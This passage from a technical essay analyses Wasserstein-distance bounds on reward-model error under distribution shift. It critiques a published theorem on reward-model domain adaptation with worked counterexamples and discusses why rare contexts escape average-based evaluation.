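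In the running example, the rare kind of context makes up 0.001 of S and 0.02 of T, so any plan must move at least 0.019 of the probability from the common kind to the rare kind, over a distance of 1. The rest can stay within its own kind and adds nothing to the total, so W1 is 0.019. We can leave responses out of this calculation because the reward model's error doesn't depend on them. If it did, we would need a distance between pairs of contexts and responses.

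### Duality and the basic bound

The Wasserstein distance can bound a performance gap once we know how much performance can change relative to the distance between contexts. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) defines the Lipschitz constant of a function f as the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / d(x, x′) over all pairs of different points. A function with a constant of 0.8 changes by at most 0.8 for each unit of distance.

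Write E_S f for the average of f over S. A theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality connects these averages to the cheapest plan:

W1(S, T) = largest value of E_S f − E_T f among functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

Half of this theorem is easy to prove, and it's the half that gives the bound. Take any function f with Lipschitz constant L and any coupling γ. The amounts in γ add up to S by starting point and to T by destination, so

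E_S f − E_T f = Σ γ(x, x′) (f(x) − f(x′)).

Each difference f(x) − f(x′) is at most L × d(x, x′). The whole sum is therefore at most L times the cost of the plan. This is true of every plan, including the cheapest, and exchanging S and T gives the same limit in the other direction. Hence

|E_S f − E_T f| ≤ L × W1(S, T).

If f is the reward model's error, the left side is the size of the error gap. In the running example, the error is 0.1 on the common kind and 0.9 on the rare kind. The two kinds are at distance 1, so L is 0.8. The bound is 0.8 × 0.019 = 0.0152, which equals the true error gap.

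The harder half of the theorem is that some function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a gap as large as W1. For the three conversation lengths, the position on the line is such a function. Its average is 0.6 in S and 1.3 in T, a gap of 0.7. Chewi and colleagues state the general result that W1 is at most ε exactly when no function with Lipschitz constant 1 has averages that differ by more than ε. So a developer who knew only L and W1 could not find a bound smaller than the basic one that held for every function with constant L.

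Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, use a related result in which the function is fixed and the distribution varies. Their function is the logistic loss used to fit preferences, −log σ(z), where z is the score difference for a pair. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. Among all distributions of z within a Wasserstein distance ε of the observed one, the worst average loss equals the observed average plus ε. They state the result for any Lipschitz function on the real line, which is too broad, because an error that can't exceed 1 can't rise by 2, however large ε is. The result does hold for the logistic loss, which has no upper limit.

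### When the bound is tight

The bound equals the true gap only if f changes at the full rate L along every route in the optimal transport plan, and either rises along all of them or falls along all of them. *Wasserstein Distances on Quantum Structures* (2025) gives the general form of this condition, in which the optimal dual functions account for the full transport cost of every move. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) similarly found in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that their bound on errors in predicted value is tight when both the reward and the environment's dynamics are linear.

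With only two kinds of context, probability can move only between those two, and the error has only one rate of change over the distance between them. The basic bound is therefore exact whatever the two errors are, so its accuracy in the running example is no evidence that it would be accurate for a real product.

A third kind of context is enough to make the bound loose. Suppose the reward model's error is 0.1 on short conversations, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.1 on long ones. The steepest change is between short and medium, so L is 0.4 and the bound is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The true averages are 0.22 on S and 0.26 on T, a gap of 0.04. Most of the 0.7 in the plan above comes from moving 0.2 of the probability from short to long conversations. This move doesn't change the average error, but the bound allows for it to raise the average by 0.24.

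The bound also becomes loose when the error changes steeply in a region where no probability mass moves. We can see this by adding to the running example a kind of context that makes up 1% of both S and T, taken from the common kind's share. It is at distance 0.1 from the common kind and has an error of 0.5. Neither the true gap nor W1 changes, but L rises from 0.8 to 4 because the error now changes by 0.4 over a distance of 0.1. The bound rises to 0.076, five times the gap.

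Opposite changes can also cancel. If 0.019 of the probability moved from contexts with an error of 0.1 to contexts with an error of 0.9, and another 0.019 made the reverse move elsewhere, the true gap would be zero. With each move covering a distance of 1 and L still at 0.8, the bound would be 0.0304. When L × W1 exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but adds no information, because the error lies between 0 and 1 and the gap therefore cannot exceed 1 anyway.

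### The value of a policy

The same reasoning covers the value gap. Let v(x) be the average true reward of a policy π's responses in context x. The value gap is then E_S v − E_T v, so we need a Lipschitz constant for v. We can derive one from separate assumptions about the policy and the reward.

- **Fixed policy and preferences.** The policy π and the true reward R are the same for S and T.
- **Lipschitz reward.** There is a distance between responses as well as between contexts, and |R(x, y) − R(x′, y′)| ≤ L_r × (d(x, x′) + d(y, y′)).
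- **Lipschitz policy.** The distribution of responses moves by at most L_π times the distance between contexts, so W1(π(· | x), π(· | x′)) ≤ L_π × d(x, x′).

Now compare two contexts x and x′. We can split the change in v by first changing the context while keeping the responses, then changing the responses:

v(x) − v(x′) = [average of R(x, y) − R(x′, y), with y from π(· | x)]
+ [average of R(x′, y) with y from π(· | x), minus its average with y from π(· | x′)].

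The first bracket compares rewards for the same response in contexts x and x′, so the Lipschitz reward assumption bounds it by L_r × d(x, x′). The second bracket compares the averages of R(x′, y) over the response distributions π(· | x) and π(· | x′). The basic bound, applied to responses instead of contexts, limits this difference to L_r × W1(π(· | x), π(· | x′)), which is at most L_r × L_π × d(x, x′) by the Lipschitz policy assumption.

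Adding the two limits shows that v has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r(1 + L_π). Applying the basic bound once more, this time to v, gives

|value gap| ≤ L_r(1 + L_π) × W1(p_S, p_T),

where p_S and p_T are the distributions of contexts alone.

In the running example, v is 0.8 on the common kind and 0.05 on the rare kind. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.019 = 0.01425 is exactly the value gap. The bound based on L_r and L_π is larger. Suppose the policy always gives one response to the common kind and another to the rare kind, the two responses are at distance 1, and each would earn a reward of 0 if given to the other kind. Then L_r is 0.8 and L_π is 1, so the bound is 0.8 × 2 × 0.019 = 0.0304, a little over twice the true gap.

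The bound is loose partly because it treats every change of response as a possible loss. In this example, switching responses on the rare kind of prompt raises the reward from 0 to 0.05. A good policy should answer an overdose question differently from a request for a poem, but the more its responses differ, the larger L_π becomes and the weaker the guarantee.

The bound assumes a fixed policy. If developers retrain the policy before deployment, we must add L_r times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new response distributions, averaged over deployment contexts. The convention about constants across contexts affects L_r as well as the value gap, so it matters here too.

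The derivation treats each context as given, but in a conversation every response becomes part of the next context. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a version for sequences of decisions, with a discount factor δ that reduces the weight of each later reward. It adds an assumption about how far a difference between two contexts can spread. Let K be the most that one turn can multiply the distance between them, counting the effect of the policy's different responses. If δK is below 1, the Lipschitz constant of the long-run value is at most

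L_r(1 + L_π) / (1 − δK).

When δ is 0, only the first response counts and we recover the earlier constant. When δ is 0.9 and K is 1, the constant is ten times larger, and once K reaches 1.12 the proof gives no bound. A better proof would not remove the problem entirely, because *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) constructs an environment with only one action in which the reward and the transitions are both Lipschitz but the long-run value is not.

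### Distributions that do not overlap

Deployment often includes contexts that never appeared in the feedback data, and S and T may have no contexts in common. Two familiar measures of the difference between S and T are then uninformative. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of T from S is infinite if T gives positive probability to any set of contexts that has probability zero under S. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to any set of contexts, equals its maximum of 1 whenever S and T have no contexts in common, however far apart those contexts are.

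Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that shifts a position on a line by c₁ in a random direction, and a model of it that shifts the position by c₂ instead. If the resulting distributions don't overlap, their total variation is 1 and their Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, but W1 is |c₁ − c₂|. W1 is therefore much smaller for a model that is wrong by 0.01 than for one that is wrong by 100. It stays finite because a plan can move probability to places where S had none, and W1 counts each move only by its length. This requires only that the average distance from some fixed point be finite under both distributions, which is always true if there is a maximum distance between contexts.

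If the running example had no rare contexts in S, W1 would be 0.02 and the bound would be 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, again equal to the true error gap. The density ratio, which measures how many times more likely a context is under T than under S, would be infinite for rare contexts.

However, the 0.8 in that calculation depends on the reward model's error on the rare kind, and S would now contain no cases of that kind to measure it on. The Lipschitz constant L has to hold for every pair of contexts, including those that no labeller has seen. Without that feedback, we have to rely on an assumption about L, and the bound is only as reliable as that assumption.

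### The choice of distance between contexts

W1 also depends on the distance we choose between individual contexts. Chewi and colleagues point out that W1 equals total variation if every pair of different contexts is at distance 1. The running example is close to this case, since its two kinds act as two points at distance 1. W1 has an advantage over total variation only when some contexts are closer together than others.

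Changing the units of distance doesn't affect the bound. If we set the distance between the two kinds at 10 instead of 1, W1 would rise to 0.19 and L would fall to 0.08, leaving the bound at 0.0152. Relative distances do matter, and changing them can change which plan is optimal. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the transport cost between two points as a modelling choice rather than a numerical detail.

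Translated requests show how the calculated bound can be too low or too loose. Suppose half of the requests to an English-language product are replaced by their Tamil translations, and the reward model's error is 0.08 higher on each translation than on the original. The true error gap is then 0.04. A distance based on meaning might put each translation only 0.05 from its original, so that W1 is 0.025. A developer who measured an L of 0.8 on English requests alone would calculate a bound of 0.02, which is half the true gap. This L is too small, because it must be at least 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6 to account for the difference in error between originals and translations. A distance based on wording might put each translation 1 away from its original, so that W1 is 0.5. An L of 0.8 would then give a bound of 0.4, which is valid if no other pair of requests requires a larger L, but is ten times the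 true gap.

A distance can also be too small to be useful. If two contexts are at distance 0 but the reward model's errors on them differ, no finite L exists. The wildlife survey and the smart home in Bakman and colleagues' experiment are close to this case if we measure distance by a language model's internal representations.

The best distance for bounding the error gap would be the difference in error itself, |f(x) − f(x′)|. Under this distance, f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and no other distance gives a smaller value of L × W1. But to use it, a developer would already have to know the reward model's error on the deployment contexts.

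## Whether the bound holds for reward models

The basic bound requires a Lipschitz constant for the reward model's error, which depends on both the reward model and what people prefer. Developers can inspect a reward model and train it so that its scores change slowly from one context to the next. They can't do the same for people's preferences, and two requests that differ by a single word may call for opposite answers.

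In January 2025, Wu and Choudhury published a bound on reward-model error that uses only the Lipschitz constant of the reward model. The bound is false as stated. The older theory behind it includes a term for the true answers in deployment, and their version omits that term.

### Domain adaptation and the joint error

Domain adaptation studies models that learn from labelled examples in a source domain and then make predictions in a target domain, where labels are scarce or absent. Here the source corresponds to S and the target to T. According to *Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022), bounds in this field usually add three terms: the model's error on the source, a measure of the difference between the domains, and a term for how well the available models can solve the problem.

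Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, credit the bound behind much of this work to Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2007 and developed the theory further in 2010. It concerns classifiers, which label each input 0 or 1. Let err_S(h, h′) be the share of inputs from S on which classifiers h and h′ disagree, and let err_S(h) be the share on which h disagrees with the true labels. Define err_T in the same way. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error on the two domains, and call this total the joint error, λ. Finally, let D be the largest difference between err_S(h, h′) and err_T(h, h′) for any two available classifiers. Then, leaving aside sampling error,

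err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h, h*) + err_T(h*)
≤ err_S(h, h*) + D + err_T(h*)
≤ err_S(h) + err_S(h*) + D + err_T(h*)
= err_S(h) + D + λ.

The first line is true because wherever h is wrong, either h disagrees with h* or h* is wrong as well. The third line uses a similar fact on S. The proof uses h* because D compares classifiers only with one another, so developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Everything that depends on the true labels in T is in λ, so computing λ requires some of those labels.

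Nicolas Courty and colleagues later built an algorithm that moves labelled source examples onto the target along the optimal transport plan. It worked well in experiments but had no theoretical guarantee. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016) proved one in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* by replacing D with W1. They measure the distance between inputs by the distance between their feature vectors, and assume that the loss is a linear function of the features with a norm of at most 1. The loss then differs between two inputs by at most the distance between them, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 and the basic bound applies. Their bound still includes the joint error λ.

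Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, use a simpler assumption, that every available model h has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. The difference |h − h′| between two such models then has a constant of at most 2K, since both can change at once. Applying the basic bound to this difference gives

err_T(h, h′) ≤ err_S(h, h′) + 2K × W1(S, T).

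This holds for any two models with constant K. The true labels may change much more abruptly than that, so Shen and colleagues go by way of h*, as in the proof above, and their final bound includes λ:

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + 2K × W1(S, T) + λ.

### The theorem for reward models

Wu and Choudhury adapted this theory for DIAL, a method that trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled responses from another. Their measure of error, introduced earlier, is the average of σ(r(x, worse response) − r(x, better response)). They assume that the reward model r has a Lipschitz constant K, so that |r(x, y) − r(x′, y′)| is at most K times the distance between (x, y) and (x′, y′), which we can take to be d(x, x′) + d(y, y′). The theorem is

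error on T ≤ error on S + 2K × ¼ × W1(S, T),

where S and T are distributions of contexts and single responses. The ¼ is the steepest slope of the logistic function σ, which it reaches when the two scores are equal. Apart from this factor, the right-hand side is Shen and colleagues' bound without λ. If the theorem were true, it would be very useful, because developers could limit the error in deployment without asking anyone there for a preference.

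The proof, in the paper's Appendix B, has four steps.

1. For any context x and responses y and y′, let g(x, y, y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). If the context and both responses change, g changes by at most K/4 times the distance between the old and new (x, y) plus the distance between the old and new (x, y′). Wu and Choudhury give the constant as 2K × ¼, which is also valid but twice as large as it needs to be.
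2. Write the reward model's error as the average of g(x, y, y′) over the comparisons in a domain.
3. For each context and response (x, y), average g over the other responses y′ that occur with it. Call the result h(x, y), and give it the constant 2K × ¼ as well.
4. Apply Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality to h, which limits the difference between its averages on S and T to 2K × ¼ × W1(S, T).

Wu and Choudhury posted the paper on 1 January 2025 and presented a version with the same main results at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference that year. This section describes the January proof. The objections that follow rest on short calculations that readers can check, and do not come from a published critique.

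### Opposite answers to similar questions

The function g equals the error only if y is the response people like less and y′ is the one they like more. A context and two responses don't include a label for which response people prefer, and the preference may be reversed in a very close context.

Suppose S contains only the question "How do I get into my locked phone?" and T contains only "How do I get into her locked phone?" The questions differ by one word, so put them at distance 0.01. There are two possible responses, a set of instructions and a refusal, at distance 1 from each other. People prefer the instructions for the first question and the refusal for the second. The reward model gives the instructions 2.2 and the refusal 0 in both contexts, so K is 2.2. If both responses are equally common in S and in T, W1 is 0.01. We then have

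error on S: σ(0 − 2.2) = 0.100
theorem's limit for T: 0.100 + 2 × 2.2 × ¼ × 0.01 = 0.111
true error on T: σ(2.2 − 0) = 0.900.

Preferences are the same in S and T here. One person could have judged both questions and preferred instructions for one and a refusal for the other. S and T differ only in which question occurs, so this is prompt shift, the case the theorem should cover.

The same problem arises when only a few questions are replaced. If 2% of the questions in T are about someone else's phone, W1 falls to 0.0002 and the theorem allows the error to rise by at most 0.00022. The true rise is 0.016, more than 70 times as much.

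A small K tightens the theorem's bound, but it also makes this kind of mistake harder to avoid, so it helps only where people's preferences also change little between similar questions. Between the two questions here, the instructions' score minus the refusal's score can change by at most 2 × 2.2 × 0.01 = 0.044. A reward model that ranks the responses correctly for one question by more than 0.044 must therefore rank them wrongly for the other.

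Pairs like this are common enough that developers test for them. XSTest, a question set that Wu and Choudhury use in one of their experiments, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which looks violent but is about a computer program.

### The other response in a comparison

The step that averages over the second response has a separate fault. The function h(x, y) depends on which responses y is up against, and these may differ between S and T. There are really two functions, h_S and h_T, and the quantity to bound is

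E_S h_S − E_T h_T = (E_S h_S − E_T h_S) + E_T (h_S − h_T).

Duality compares the averages of a single function over two distributions, so at best it bounds the first bracket. The proof gives no bound on the last term. Even the bound on the first bracket may not hold, because the usual second response may change abruptly from one context to the next, and then h_S is not Lipschitz.

Four answers to one question are enough to show the effect. The reward model scores them as follows.

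| Answer | Reward model's score | True order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.6 | third |
| B | 4.4 | fourth |
| C | 2.2 | best |
| D | 0 | second |

In S, labellers compare A with B and C with D equally often. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly and scores the better one 2.2 higher each time, so its error is 0.10. In T, the comparisons are A with D and B with C, and the reward model ranks both pairs incorrectly. D is better than A but scores 6.6 lower, for an error of 0.999. C is better than B but scores 2.2 lower, for an error of 0.900. The average error in T is 0.95.

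Each answer occurs a quarter of the time in both S and T. The two distributions of contexts and single responses are therefore identical, so W1 is 0 and the theorem limits the error on T to 0.10 for any choice of distance and K.

Something similar could easily happen in practice. Suppose half the responses come from a strong language model and half from a weak one. If every comparison in the feedback data pairs a response from the strong model with one from the weak model, a reward model can do well just by recognising the strong model's style. It might then do no better than chance when both responses in a pair come from the same model, even though the overall mix of responses is the same.

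### Shared preferences

Both counterexamples use the same true reward for S and T. Wu and Choudhury assume this throughout, as do Shen and colleagues, who say domain adaptation always assumes a shared labelling function. Redko and colleagues instead define a separate labelling function for each domain, and any disagreement between the two raises λ.

If labellers' and users' preferences differ, the theorem fails even when the contexts, responses and pairings are identical. For the question about one's own phone, suppose all the labellers prefer instructions but one in ten users would prefer a refusal. W1 is 0, so the theorem limits the error to 0.10, but the true error among users is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18.

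Wu and Choudhury assume shared preferences because, they argue, people's choices reflect concepts that don't depend on the domain. This is plausible for some qualities of an answer, such as whether it addresses the question. Their language experiments don't test the assumption, because they translate English comparisons into Korean, Thai and Chinese but keep the English choices, so the preferences are shared by construction. In *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017) object to the corresponding assumption in their own field. They see no clear reason why labels should depend on inputs in the same way once the two domains are aligned, though many methods assume this.

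### Restoring the joint error

The older theory can give a correct theorem for the same measure of error. Put the two responses of each comparison in random order, as y₁ and y₂. Let p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) be the reward model's probability that people prefer y₁, and let c be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If people prefer y₁, the error is 1 − p, and if they prefer y₂ it is p. In both cases the error is |p − c|, the form that Shen and colleagues use. Since p has a Lipschitz constant of K/4, their argument gives

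error on T ≤ error on S + (K/2) × W1(unlabelled comparisons) + λ.

The distance between two comparisons is the distance for (x, y₁) plus the distance for (x, y₂). λ is the lowest total error on S and T that any single reward model with constant K could achieve. The constant K/2 equals Wu and Choudhury's 2K × ¼. Their theorem omits λ and measures distance between single responses instead of whole comparisons.

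For the two phone questions, λ is at least 0.989. If a reward model favours instructions for one's own phone, it favours them almost equally for someone else's, so it makes any error on one question that it avoids on the other. The bound comes to 0.100 + 0.022 + 0.989 = 1.11, which is true but vacuous.

The bound also allows the error to rise by 0.20 even when S and T are identical. With K at 2.2 and no two responses more than 1 apart, the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 2.2, so even the best reward model has an error of 0.10 on each domain and λ is at least 0.20. Since λ depends on preferences in T, developers with no labels from deployment cannot check that it is small.

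### Comparing ordered triples

We can remove λ if we include the preference in the distribution. We represent each comparison as an ordered triple (x, preferred response, rejected response), where x is the context, and measure W1 between the distributions of these triples in S and T. The distance between two triples is the distance between their (x, preferred response) pairs plus the distance between their (x, rejected response) pairs.

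The error on a triple is σ(r(x, rejected) − r(x, preferred)). This is one fixed function of the triple, the same in S and T, and the calculation in the first step of Wu and Choudhury's proof shows that its Lipschitz constant is at most K/4. The basic bound then gives

|error on T − error on S| ≤ (K/4) × W1(ordered triples).

This version needs no assumption about how preferences vary between contexts. Preferences can also differ between S and T, because a change in preferences changes the distribution of triples, which W1 measures. When one in ten users prefers a refusal, 0.1 of the probability has to move a distance of 2, from (x, instructions, refusal) to (x, refusal, instructions). W1 is therefore 0.2, and the bound for T is 0.100 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.21, compared with a true error of 0.18.

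For the two phone questions, the triples are (own phone, instructions, refusal) and (her phone, refusal, instructions), which are 2.02 apart. The bound is 0.100 + 0.55 × 2.02 = 1.21, which is vacuous because the error can't exceed 1. The bound would be more useful for a less confident reward model. If K and the lead of the instructions were both 1, the error would be 0.27 on S and 0.73 on T, and the bound on the T error would be 0.77.

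The drawback is that somebody has to collect preferences from deployment. A developer who had them could measure the error on T directly, by averaging σ(r(x, rejected) − r(x, preferred)) over the new comparisons. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error would be at most 0.016, so there would be little reason to calculate a bound. The result is more useful as a conditional guarantee, which a developer can use before launch to calculate how large the error could become if the distribution of triples moved by a given amount.

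Courty and colleagues also lacked target labels when they measured W1 between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so they used the model's own predictions instead. For preferences, this would mean using the reward model to label the preferred response in each deployment comparison. In the phone example, the instructions would be labeled as preferred both times, and the two sets of triples would be only 0.02 apart, so the distance would again fail to reveal the problem. Courty and colleagues' bound remains valid because it includes a joint error term for the source and target, but computing that term requires true labels.

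### Assuming a smooth true reward

Another repair keeps W1 between unlabelled contexts and responses but assumes that preferences are smooth as well. Suppose the true reward R has a Lipschitz constant K_R, and measure the error as |r(x, y) − R(x, y)|. Between any two points, this error can change by at most the change in r plus the change in R. Its constant is therefore at most K + K_R, and

|error gap| ≤ (K + K_R) × W1(S, T).

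Each error now belongs to a single response, so it doesn't matter which other response it is up against.

In the running example, the bound equals the true gap. With the policy's responses filled in, the learned score is 0.9 on the common kind and 0.95 on the rare kind, and the true reward is 0.8 and 0.05, respectively. The two kinds are at distance 1, so K is 0.05 and K_R is 0.75. Their sum is 0.8, the constant used earlier, so the bound is 0.8 × 0.019 = 0.0152. Almost all of the constant comes from the true reward. A developer who assumed the true reward was as smooth as the reward model would use 0.05 + 0.05 and get a bound of 0.0019, an eighth of the true gap.

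Unlabelled data from deployment contain no information about K_R. In the phone example, suppose the true reward is 2.2 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. The true reward of each response then changes by 2.2 over a distance of 0.01, so K_R is 220. The reward model has no error on S and an error of 2.2 on T, and the bound is (2.2 + 220) × 0.01 = 2.222. This is very close to the actual error, but calculating it requires already knowing that a single word can reverse the right answer. Someone who assumed that K_R was 2.2 would get a bound of 0.044, far below the actual error.

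*Towards Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Domain-Transformer* (2022) makes a similar trade in domain adaptation. It proves a bound without λ by assuming that the true labelling functions of both domains are among the functions the model could learn, and concludes that reducing the Wasserstein distance is then enough for adaptation to succeed. For reward models, the assumption would be that some reward model with constant K predicts people's preferences perfectly. The phone questions violate this assumption for any moderate K.

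This repair also changes what we mean by error, and |r − R| again depends on the convention about constants in each context. If we subtract the score of one reference response from all the others, that score may itself change with the context, so the subtraction can double both Lipschitz constants. To get back to preferences, we can use the ¼ slope of σ again. If r and R are both on the Bradley-Terry scale, then

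preference error on T ≤ preference error of R itself on T + ½ × average of |r − R| on T.

The first term on the right is the error that a perfect reward model would have. It is at most 0.5, but its exact value is unknown without preferences from T.

A milder assumption is that R changes slowly along most of the transport plan. Courty and colleagues call this probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. Choose a rate s, and let φ be the share of probability that the plan assigns to pairs of points between which R changes by more than s times their distance. Along the rest of the plan, the error changes by at most K + s per unit of distance. On the exceptional share, it changes by at most M, the largest possible error. So

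|error gap| ≤ (K + s) × W1(S, T) + φ × M.

In the running example, with s at 0.1 and M at 1, the 0.019 of the probability that changes kind is exceptional. The bound is 0.15 × 0.019 + 0.019 = 0.022, compared with a true gap of 0.0152. This is a little looser, but a few preference reversals no longer make the constant enormous. However, the developer has to know how much of the transport plan the reversals affect, which again requires judgements from deployment.

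### Making the distributions match

DIAL and many earlier methods try to reduce the distance instead of measuring it. They train a model to represent inputs from S and T so that the two distributions look alike. If W1 between the representations falls to 0, Wu and Choudhury's theorem implies that the error on T is no larger than the error on S. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which this distance is 0 and classification still goes wrong.

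In their example, inputs from S are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and inputs from T between 1 and 2. The true label is 1 for inputs above −½ on S and for inputs below 1½ on T. A classifier that assigns 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes on either. A representation that adds 1 to every input from S and subtracts 1 from every input from T makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so W1 falls from 2 to 0. But the inputs labeled 1 are now in the upper half of that interval for S and the lower half for T. Any classifier that receives only the representation gets each point wrong in exactly one of the two domains. Its error rates on S and T therefore add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other, and the joint error has risen from 0 to 1.

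Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the total error of such methods when the labels have different frequencies in the two domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from such a limit that matching representations is fundamentally flawed in those cases. The result doesn't help much with preferences, because when the two responses are listed in random order, people prefer the first one half the time in every domain. The methods can still fail when label frequencies match, as in the example above, where half the labels are 1 in both domains.

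Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this danger as a limitation of DIAL. In their example, a reward model learns to pick the odd one out from lists of several fruits and one vegetable, and is then used on lists of several vegetables and one fruit. It could match up the representations of fruit and vegetables and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is always right on the source and always wrong on the target. They suggest making the target data more diverse, so that the model has to represent the odd item as the odd one out.

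More target data won't always be enough. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a square in which the source covers the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target covers the other two. The rules "in the right half" and "in the lower half" pick out the same points on the source but opposite points on the target, so a method with labels only from the source has no basis for choosing between them. The paper treats this as a case where adaptation is impossible without overlap or further assumptions.

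Preference data could have the same structure. If the longer response in the feedback data were always the more accurate one, "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the more accurate response" would fit every comparison equally well. In deployment, the policy might produce long wrong responses and short correct ones. A few labelled comparisons from deployment would show which rule people follow, but unlabelled responses would not, however many were collected.

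## Rare contexts and why averages miss them

A few labelled comparisons can show how people judge a kind of context only if they include that kind. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 test contexts from the feedback distribution of the running example, where the rare kind makes up 0.1% of contexts. Each draw misses the rare kind with probability 0.999, so the whole test set misses it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The developer would need about 3,000 contexts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one context of the rare kind.

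A few rare contexts barely change the average error. It is 0.1 for a test set with none, 0.1008 with one and 0.1024 with three. In a real test set, the error would also vary among common contexts. If its standard deviation were 0.2, the average over 1,000 contexts would have a standard error of 0.006, far more than the 0.0008 that one rare context adds.

Failures can be much rarer than the contexts they occur in. If the policy answered one overdose question in a hundred badly, a bad answer would occur about once in 100,000 conversations drawn from S and once in 5,000 drawn from T. A test with no failures in n independent draws rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. A clean result on 1,000 contexts is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily conversations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer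 and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme example. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion deployment prompts will contain about a hundred.

### A lower limit for any learner

Training data have the same problem as test data. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a minimum loss that no method of learning from comparisons can avoid when some contexts are rare. The paper calls these contexts hard. The proof below uses two possible responses, A and B, and the following symbols:

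- α is the probability that a context is hard.
- n is the number of contexts that the learner is shown. It may ask for one label on each.
- ε measures how informative a label is. In a hard context, the labeller picks the better response with probability ½ + ε.
- γ is the average true reward lost by giving the wrong response in every hard context and the right one everywhere else. If a wrong response costs Δ on average, γ = αΔ. (Here γ no longer stands for a transport plan.)
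- κ(ε) = 2ε log((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) is the information that one label from a hard context gives about which response is better.

The theorem compares two possible worlds. Response A is better in every hard context in the first world, and response B is better in the second. The worlds are otherwise identical. Whatever the learner does, its expected loss in at least one of them is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−nακ(ε)).

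The proof has four steps.

1. Let b be the share of hard contexts in which the trained policy gives response B, weighted by how much the choice matters. The policy loses γb in the first world and γ(1 − b) in the second. These add up to γ, so no policy does well in both.
2. The learner chooses b after seeing a record of contexts and labels. Let P and Q be the distributions of that record in the two worlds. The average of the two expected losses is smallest if the learner picks, for each record, the response that is better in the world where that record is more likely. The average is then γ × e, where e = ½ Σ min(P, Q) is the error rate of the best possible guess about which world the learner is in.
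3. An inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber states that e is at least ¼ exp(−KL(P, Q)). It follows from two facts. Since Σ min(P, Q) × Σ max(P, Q) is at least (Σ √(PQ))², and Σ max(P, Q) is at most 2, the sum of the minima is at least half of (Σ √(PQ))². By Jensen's inequality, (Σ √(PQ))² is at least exp(−KL(P, Q)).
4. The KL divergence of a record is the sum of the divergences of its parts. Contexts have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do labels on common contexts, so neither adds anything. Each label on a hard context adds κ(ε), and the learner can expect at most nα of them, since it doesn't control which contexts come up. KL(P, Q) is therefore at most nακ(ε).

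The larger of the two losses is at least their average, which gives the bound.

With α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, labellers pick the better response 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.4 in the Bradley-Terry model. The learner can expect ten labels on hard contexts. κ is 0.081, nακ is 0.81 and the exponential factor is 0.44, so the learner must lose at least 0.11γ. The actual loss is larger. With exactly ten labels, a majority vote, with ties broken by a coin flip, picks the wrong response 27% of the time, for a loss of 0.27γ.

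If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is at most α. The average loss guaranteed by the theorem is therefore at most 0.0011 in this example, too small for any ordinary evaluation to detect. Within the hard contexts, the same loss is at least 11% of the difference between a right and a wrong response.

### A learner that recognises hard contexts

Gaikwad also considers a learner with a perfect detector for hard contexts. This learner draws contexts until the detector has flagged T of them, has those T labelled, and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²), so T = log(γ/η)/(2ε²) labels are enough to bring the expected loss down to a target η. Since one context in 1/α is hard, the expected number of contexts drawn is

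log(γ/η) / (2αε²).

By a cautious estimate, the learner in the example needs 115 labels to reduce the loss to a tenth of γ, and has to draw about 11,500 contexts to find them. About 40 labels would actually be enough.

The lower limit still applies to a learner with the detector, although the paper presents the detector as a way to overcome it. The proof holds even if the learner knows which contexts are hard. The detector reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of contexts that must be drawn. Without it, a learner would need labels on all 11,500 contexts and would have to work out afterwards which were hard. A learner that could never work that out would need far more labels. If labels on common contexts were coin flips, for example, 50.1% of all labels would favour A in the first world, and by the same calculation, detecting so small a difference would require about 1.15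 million labels.

Real detectors make mistakes, and the paper's theorem about them is wrong. Let τ be the share of hard contexts that the detector flags and φ the share of common contexts that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged contexts that are really hard is

ατ / (ατ + (1 − α)φ).

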